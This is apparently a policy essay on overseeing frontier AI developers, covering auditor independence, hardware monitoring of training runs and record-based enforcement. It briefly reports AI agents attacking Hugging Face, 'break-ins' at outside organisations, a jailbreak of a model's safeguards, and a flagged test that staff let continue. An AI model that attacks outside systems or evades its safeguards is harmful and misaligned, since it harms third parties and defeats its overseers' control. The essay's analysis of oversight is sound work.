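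Financial auditing had a similar problem. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, more for consulting and other services than for the audit. After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit listed companies and can bar them. Listed companies and brokers fund the board through compulsory fees. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with government approval of its standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also propose cooling-off periods for staff who move between developers and auditors, disclosure of financial ties, and standard contracts so that companies can't shop for lenient terms.

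Standard contracts would leave developers free to choose a lenient evaluator. Assigning evaluators would remove that choice, and an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports doing so. Until recently, industrial plants there chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system. For a random group of plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy.

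Under the usual system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the real figure was higher. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the plants they audited then reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment achieved on its own. Smoke is also easier to measure than a model's willingness to deceive. Gujarat had plenty of auditors, whereas only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier model. If a random draw chose METR half the time, Anthropic's competitors would still object.

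A workable system might let each developer strike one or two names from an approved list of evaluators before an independent body chose from the rest. A levy on all frontier developers could pay for the work, and a second team could repeat part of each assessment, as in Gujarat. A developer then couldn't cut off evaluators' income by complaining about them. The independent body would also need the power to require access, because otherwise a developer could refuse any evaluator it sent.

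Amodei's November essay includes embedded evaluators among its five principles for AI legislation. A law could require developers to admit evaluators they hadn't picked, which no voluntary agreement has yet done.

A developer can also ignore evaluators who are honest and well funded. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions. Charnock and colleagues suggest making a named senior employee accountable for the company's response, and referring serious unresolved concerns to a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. They also want each developer to publish which recommendations it will adopt.

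### What computing hardware can reveal

Monitoring hardware requires less trust in the developer. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which use a great deal of electricity and are hard to hide. Inspectors could start by comparing chip sales, power use and satellite images with the data centres a developer declares. They would then know how much training the developer could do, though they would still not know what it was training.

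Inspectors could use sensors on a data centre's power supply and network to help detect large training runs. The chips in a large run exchange data almost constantly, while chips answering customers' questions usually work in much smaller groups. Heavy, steady data traffic across a whole data centre is therefore evidence of a large run. Inspectors could also restrict connections between groups of chips, so that a developer could keep serving customers but would struggle to train a large model.

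A developer could let inspectors check what a run contains by recording it in segments and giving them a cryptographic fingerprint of each one. It couldn't alter the record later without changing the fingerprints. Inspectors would then choose segments at random and repeat them on machines that both sides trusted. If 5% of the segments broke the rules, checking 60 of them would give inspectors about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. If only 0.5% did, the chance would fall to about 26%. Random checks would also miss anything run on a chip that the developer never declared.

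In *Verification for International AI Governance*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) studied how countries that distrust one another and may try to cheat could use methods like these. They found that countries could probably verify many kinds of agreement, especially rules for large-scale AI development and use, without speculative advances in technology. But many of the methods still need substantial research and development before a developer could install them.

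Hardware monitoring works best for enforcing limits on scale. It could help confirm that Anthropic hadn't started the main training of its next flagship model during its six-week delay. It would be less useful for judging the smaller research projects that Anthropic kept running, because small projects leave weaker traces. Reinforcement learning is also hard to identify, because much of it consists of a model generating answers, which looks a lot like serving customers.

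A limit on computing power also loosens as training methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given result halved every year, a developer could do four times as much after two years under the same limit. Negotiators would have to lower the limit or measure capabilities as well.

Even perfect knowledge of a developer's chips would reveal little about safety. During the Hugging Face attack, power meters would have shown that OpenAI's computers were busy, just as they were on any other day. Only someone reading the agents' messages could have seen what the agents were planning.

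These checks would place a heavy burden on an honest developer. Monitoring equipment would sit close to its model weights and its customers' data, so a flaw in the equipment could help a thief steal them. Recording and repeating parts of a training run would use chips that the developer could otherwise use for research. American and Chinese developers would each want proof that the other side hadn't built a spying device into the sensors, which is one reason to design and test the sensors jointly.

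Embedded evaluators and hardware monitoring would work better together than separately. Evaluators can read the logs and ask what a training run is for, but they can't know about a data centre that nobody has mentioned to them. Hardware inspectors can look for missing chips and unexplained power use, then ask the evaluators whether the company has accounted for them.

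## Should developers with worse records face stricter rules?

Few people know how to examine a frontier developer from the inside, so a regulator has to decide where to send them. It could examine all large developers equally, or concentrate on those that have broken the rules before. The AI laws passed so far mostly treat developers alike, while regulators of banks, factories and mines have long watched poor performers more closely.

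### One rule for every large developer

AI laws usually single out developers by how much computing they used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

| Law | Which developers | Main duties | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training took more than 10²⁵ operations | Test for and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
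| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; the heaviest duties start at $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in annual revenue | Much like California's, but with 72 hours to report an incident | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

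The EU's duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. It can also order a model off the EU market. Illinois's SB 315 followed in early 2026. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* groups it with the California and New York laws as transparency legislation, which requires developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report critical incidents.

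The fines differ far more than the duties. For a developer with annual revenue of $30 billion, the EU's maximum fine is $900 million. California's is $1 million per violation, which the same developer takes in about every twenty minutes. California's fine therefore makes the penalty S in the inequality V + pS > C almost zero unless prosecutors can prove many violations. New York's higher fine for later violations is a small element of record-based oversight, but a developer with three violations would still have to give the regulator the same documents as a developer with none.

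Amodei's five principles for federal legislation, from his November essay, go well beyond disclosure:

1. Risk assessment. Developers would assess a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other national-security risks. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
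3. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier company would have to admit them.
4. A speed limit. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a developer couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors, with narrow exceptions for safety work.
5. Pacing. An agency would set capability thresholds and block models that reached them without matching safety and security measures.

Under the pacing principle, the agency could block a model whose safeguards hadn't kept up with its abilities, even if the model posed no imminent danger. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic already requires itself to wait 14 days after training a model before using it for research into greater capabilities.

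All five principles would bind careful and careless developers equally. The advantages are that nobody has to judge a company's character, a new company with no record is covered from its first large model, and officials have less room to play favourites.

The weakness of a uniform rule is that two companies can satisfy it with very different amounts of effort. Zvi Mowshowitz, on thezvi, likes the idea of mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone could specify one that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. He worries that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could game them too if they chose to. He adds that testing and auditing need consequences attached to be effective.

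### Rules that respond to conduct

The best-known scheme for matching enforcement to conduct is the enforcement pyramid, which the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite set out in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). The regulator starts at the base with persuasion. If the company resists, the regulator moves up through warning letters, civil fines, criminal penalties and suspension of the company's licence to permanent loss of the licence. If the company cooperates, the regulator moves back down. Most cases should end near the base because both sides know the regulator can impose harsher penalties.

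The enforcement pyramid needs a severe penalty at the top and penalties that increase gradually below it. If a regulator can only punish a company by closing it, the regulator will rarely dare to do so, and the company knows this. California's law has the opposite problem, because the state has no licence to suspend and the maximum fine is one a frontier developer would barely notice.

Ayres and Braithwaite also describe "enforced self-regulation", in which a company writes its own rules, the regulator approves them or sends them back, and the company can then be punished for breaking them. SB 53 comes close to this but does not require the regulator's approval, so a framework as loosely worded as xAI's can still legally count as one.

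Banking supervisors go further and judge people before anything has gone wrong. In the EU, anyone who wants to buy 10% or more of a bank must notify the supervisor, which normally has 60 working days to object. The supervisor considers the buyer's reputation and finances, the experience of any proposed managers, whether the bank could still follow the rules that apply to it, and any suspicion of money laundering. A buyer can fail this assessment, which lawyers call a "fit and proper" test, without having broken a banking rule.

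A test of a developer's owners would matter most for AI developers that one person controls, such as Meta and xAI. It would also close a loophole in any scheme based on developers' records. Under such a scheme alone, a developer with a bad record could move its staff and models into a new company that has no record. A test of the owners would still apply to them there.

A law that lets regulators reject owners with bad records would be much harder to apply to existing owners than to new ones. In 2016 the European Central Bank objected to Silvio Berlusconi's stake of more than 10% in Banca Mediolanum because he had a conviction for tax fraud. The EU's Court of Justice annulled the decision in 2024. It found that Berlusconi had already owned the stake and that a merger inside the banking group had only changed its form, so he hadn't acquired anything for the central bank to oppose. A similar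 law for AI might give a regulator a say over the merger that SpaceX and Tesla are exploring, but probably not over Musk's existing control of xAI.

### Why firms in good standing still cheat

In *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988), the economist Winston Harrington showed that a regulator can get more compliance from the same inspectors by using each firm's record. He wanted to explain why American factories seemed to obey pollution rules fairly often even though inspections were rare and fines were small.

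Suppose compliance costs a firm 4 a year and the fine for a violation is 10. If the regulator inspects each firm with probability 0.25 in a given year, a violator expects to pay 2.5 a year. That is less than the cost of complying, so no firm complies.

Now suppose the regulator divides firms into two groups. It inspects those in good standing with probability 0.1 and those on a watch list with probability 0.3. If it catches a firm in good standing breaking the rules, it puts that firm on the watch list. A watched firm leaves the list when an inspection finds it compliant. Firms discount next year's costs by 5%.

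Consider a firm that violates while in good standing and complies while watched. Let G be its total expected cost from now on if it starts in good standing, and W the total if it starts on the watch list. Then

G = 1 + 0.95(0.9G + 0.1W)

W = 4 + 0.95(0.3G + 0.7W).

The firm's long-run costs are G ≈ 33.3 in good standing and W ≈ 40.2 on the list, so being listed costs it about 7. A watched firm complies, even though complying costs 4 and the expected fine for violating is only 3, because complying also brings a 30% chance of leaving the list, worth 0.3 × 0.95 × 7, or about 2. A firm in good standing violates, because violating costs 1 in expected fines plus about 0.7 for the risk of being listed, far less than the 4 it would spend on complying.

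Each year 10% of the firms in good standing join the list and 30% of those on it leave. These flows balance when 25% of all firms are on the list, so average inspections are 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.15.

| How the regulator inspects | Average inspections per firm each year | Share of the time that firms comply |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 0.25 | 0.25 | 0% |
| 0.1 in good standing, 0.3 on the watch list | 0.15 | 25% |
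| Everyone slightly above 0.4 | Slightly above 0.4 | 100% |

The regulator gets some compliance instead of none and saves two-fifths of its inspections. Real regulators appear to benefit from a similar approach. The US Environmental Protection Agency labels some repeat offenders high-priority violators and fines them more. In *Escalation of Scrutiny* (2020), Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer fitted a model to data on industrial plants and estimated that if the agency ignored plants' records but held fines constant, the damage from air pollution would rise by 164%.

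But three-quarters of the firms in Harrington's example are violating the rules at any given time. That may be tolerable for pollution, but not when any single developer could cause a catastrophe. If five developers behaved like these firms, all five would be complying at once about 0.1% of the time.

Inspecting the watched firms more often can't fix this. A firm that complied all the time would pay 4 a year whether or not it was on the list, so the list wouldn't deter it from trying a violation while in good standing. The list has to impose some extra burden. If watched firms also lost 11 a year, perhaps because they needed approval for every release, firms in this example would comply in both groups.

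The saving also matters less for AI. An environmental agency has thousands of plants to cover, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. Qualified evaluators are scarce, but if a catastrophe is possible, training more evaluators seems better than leaving the apparently reliable developers mostly unwatched.

### Records are short and disputed

A frontier developer's record contains few events, and luck plays a large part in them. Suppose, hypothetically, that a careful developer has a 20% chance of a serious incident in a given year and a careless one has a 40% chance. If a developer is equally likely to be either, an incident that year raises the chance that it is careless from 50% to only 67%. If every developer that had an incident faced stricter rules, about a third of them would be careful developers. That error rate is acceptable if the stricter rules mean a second team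 of evaluators for six months, but not if they mean losing the right to release models.

Records also go out of date quickly. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A clean record with last year's models is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a developer can control next year's.

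Regulators that wait until a record is beyond dispute may act too late. US mine-safety law lets inspectors order miners out of dangerous areas more readily once a mine has a pattern of serious violations. In 2010 a violation counted towards that pattern only after the owner's appeals had ended, so owners could keep a mine from qualifying by contesting citations. A computer error had also stopped the regulator from warning the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia that it was close to qualifying. An explosion there killed 29 miners that April. In 2013 the regulator changed its rule so that it no longer had to wait for appeals.

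When facts are disputed, it makes sense to require stronger evidence for harsher measures. Extra inspections do limited damage to an innocent company, so credible evidence should be enough to justify them, while a large fine or a suspension should require proof. OpenAI has admitted that its agents attacked Hugging Face, so a regulator could have increased scrutiny at once. California's further allegations could justify questions, but a regulator should not treat them as part of OpenAI's record before a court has ruled.

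A record-based scheme could also discourage the kind of search that uncovered Anthropic's fourth break-in. Aviation has a partial remedy for this problem: US regulators normally waive the penalty for a pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it to a confidential NASA system within ten days. AI regulators could likewise treat a promptly reported incident more leniently than one that a victim or journalist had to expose. They would still need to act on the report's findings, because a company that reports honestly can still be dangerous.

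### Would strict rules protect the leaders?

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. David Sacks suspects the leading AI companies of this, and Olson reports that the venture capitalist Bill Gurley has raised the same concern.

Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, cites a claim that model legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress starts at 10²⁵ operations, about 1% of what today's frontier models need. A bill with that threshold could burden companies far from the frontier.

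The framework Anthropic published in June, however, covers only developers that also earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. If the bill kept that condition, most small companies would be exempt. Fixed costs would still weigh more heavily on the smaller developers it covered. A $30 million compliance department would take 5% of revenue from a developer earning $600 million and 0.1% from one earning $30 billion. Charging for inspections in proportion to revenue would reduce the larger developer's advantage.

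Two of Amodei's other positions are hard to reconcile with a simple plan to capture the regulator. He wants states to remain free in most areas to pass stricter laws, and he doesn't want compliance with a federal law to protect a company from being sued. A company writing rules to suit itself would normally ask for limits on state laws and protection from lawsuits. But when a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted leaked in October, one of the company's top lobbyists publicly promised revisions, including on whether federal rules would override state ones, according to UA.News. It is reasonable to judge Anthropic more by the text its lobbyists give Congress than by its chief executive's essays.

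The economist Alex Tabarrok, whom UA.News also cites, replies that real regulatory capture tends to happen slowly and mostly out of public view, whereas people are arguing about AI rules in the open. That is somewhat reassuring about the passage of a law, but the years afterwards, when the public has lost interest and the companies still employ lobbyists, are a greater concern.

Karpf thinks embedded evaluators could be captured. If they sit beside Anthropic's staff, do similar work and earn a fifth as much, he expects them to apply for jobs there eventually. He points out that bank supervisors can work inside banks only because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. That supports requiring embedded evaluators by law, though doing so wouldn't close the pay gap.

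To guard against regulatory capture, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed letting a public-interest group see everything the regulator sees, take part in its negotiations with the company, and have the same right to sue when the company breaks the rules. For AI, some of the information would be too dangerous to share widely, but a few outsiders cleared to see it could still notice if a regulator had stopped escalating its enforcement.

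Record-based oversight could reduce or worsen the entrenchment of established developers. If a good record earned lighter rules, Anthropic and Google could build one over many years, while a new developer would have none. If new developers started with the lightest rules instead, careless people would have a reason to found new companies. Starting every developer under the same strict rules avoids both problems.

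### What limits an official with a grudge?

The more a rule depends on an official's opinion of a company, the easier it is to use against a company the official dislikes. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how much damage a single decision can do when no statute sets out the grounds for it.

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, three days after it released the model. It had less than ninety minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo. The letter barred foreign nationals anywhere, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

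The two sides disagree about what led to this. Sacks says a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a way to get past Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak) that could make a cyber weapon work. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a narrow technique that had found a few minor, already known flaws. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find such flaws without a jailbreak.

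The letter did little to settle the matter. It relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China, yet it covered all foreign nationals, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The letter didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models served. Letting someone query a model over the internet may not count as an export at all. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that an executive order finalised earlier that month had expressly ruled out mandatory licensing or pre-clearance of frontier models. Commerce withdrew the restrictions on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

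Some evidence suggests that politics played a part. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as vindication of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. But DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Anthropic received an order rather than a request, but if Sacks is right, it had already turned down a request.

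By that account, the government followed the pyramid, trying persuasion before force, but it had no options in between. A regulator with adequate statutory powers could have required a fix within a week, limited the model's cyber features, or fined Anthropic for each day of delay.

Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* gives the best case for the government, which is that officials who fear a dangerous leak should stop it first and argue about the technical merits later. This is right when the harm would be irreversible. But officials who are allowed to act without proof should have to provide it soon afterwards, and Commerce never had to.

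Courts were too slow to help. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and the restrictions on Fable 5 ended a week later. Judges had been fairly quick in Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon. In March, the same month as the formal designation, Judge Lin blocked the government's measures and called them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to JURIST's *US District Judge blocks government ban on Anthropic AI* (2026). Even at that speed, a ruling on Fable 5 might have come after the suspension ended. A developer can lose many customers during an unlawful shutdown of a few weeks without a court ever ruling on it.

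The Pentagon cases also show how much depends on a statute's exact wording. One of the two laws the Pentagon used defines a supply chain risk as something "an adversary" might do, and the California court held that this didn't cover a supplier enforcing its contract in good faith. The other refers to "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the appeals court in Washington decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks fits that definition whatever the motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the court's majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but the judges considered them irrelevant.

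A law that let officials restrict "untrustworthy" developers would be at least as open to broad interpretation. Officials could hold Anthropic's refusal to drop two limits on military use against it, even though that refusal is its best evidence of trustworthiness. The law should therefore define a bad record by specific acts, such as hiding an incident or breaking a published safeguard, and exclude disagreement with the government.

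Days before the Fable letter arrived, Amodei had proposed that the government be able to block a model only over four risks (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three). Under his proposal, the government would take account of outside tests, and there would be protection against political favouritism. These limits would suit Anthropic, which faced a hostile administration, but they would protect its rivals just as well under a different administration.

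Lawmakers could provide such protection by requiring an agency that suspends a model to publish its reasons, leaving out dangerous details, and to state what the developer must do to get the suspension lifted. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* asks for much the same from Commerce. Lawmakers could also require the agency to run the same test on comparable models. Had Commerce tried the technique on GPT-5.5, it would have either disproved Anthropic's main defence or found a second model to restrict. They could also make an emergency suspension lapse after perhaps ten days unless an independent panel renewed it.

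### A strict floor with extra scrutiny on top

These limits make record-based oversight safer, but Harrington's warning about firms in good standing still applies. The natural response is to combine the two designs. Every frontier developer, however good its record, would have to meet a demanding common standard on anything that could cause a catastrophe, and those with poor records would face additional requirements.

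With Harrington's numbers, if the regulator inspects every firm with probability 0.45, the expected fine is 4.5, so firms with a compliance cost of 4 always comply, whatever list they are on. But a developer that is further behind and has a compliance cost of 7 would ignore the standard and, on average, get caught after a little over two years. If the regulator then inspected it with probability 0.8, the expected fine would rise to 8 and it would comply.

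If a developer can leave the watch list after one clean inspection, it soon starts violating again and complies only 36% of the time overall. Requiring three clean inspections raises compliance to about 63%. Raising the fine from 10 to 16 works better still, because the expected fine under ordinary inspections becomes 7.2 and the developer complies all the time without any watch list.

In the United States, larger fines for everyone should probably come before special rules for developers with poor records. Extra scrutiny is still useful, because no regulator knows every developer's true costs, and a fine can't deter a company that doesn't notice its own failures. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff let a test continue after a monitoring tool had flagged it, and extra scrutiny might have helped more in that case than a bigger fine.

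| | Every frontier developer | A developer with a poor record |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | One embedded team | A second team that the regulator chooses |
| Using a new model to improve its successors | After 60 days | After 90 days or more |
| Internal use of a new model | After a risk assessment | After the regulator approves the assessment |
| Incident reports | Same deadline and definitions for all | The same, plus regular searches of old records |
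| Way out | – | Several clean inspections over a fixed period |

(The details are illustrative, though the waiting periods come from Amodei's proposed range.)

In the summer of 2026, such a scheme would have put OpenAI on the watch list first, for the attack on Hugging Face and the warnings it had missed. Anthropic would probably have joined it after admitting break-ins at three organisations. xAI might also have qualified if its late safety documents had been legally required. The two developers with the highest safety ratings could therefore have been the first to face extra scrutiny, partly because they had disclosed the most. Common reporting rules are essential because, without them, Meta and Google could stay off the list by disclosing little, and other developers would learn to do the same.

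The scheme also couldn't reach a developer that refuses inspectors and publishes its models for anyone to download. Hot Air argues that Amodei's law would bind only American companies, while Chinese developers have released open-weight models almost every month this year. A country can't put a downloaded model on a watch list, though it can bar the developer from selling its services there.
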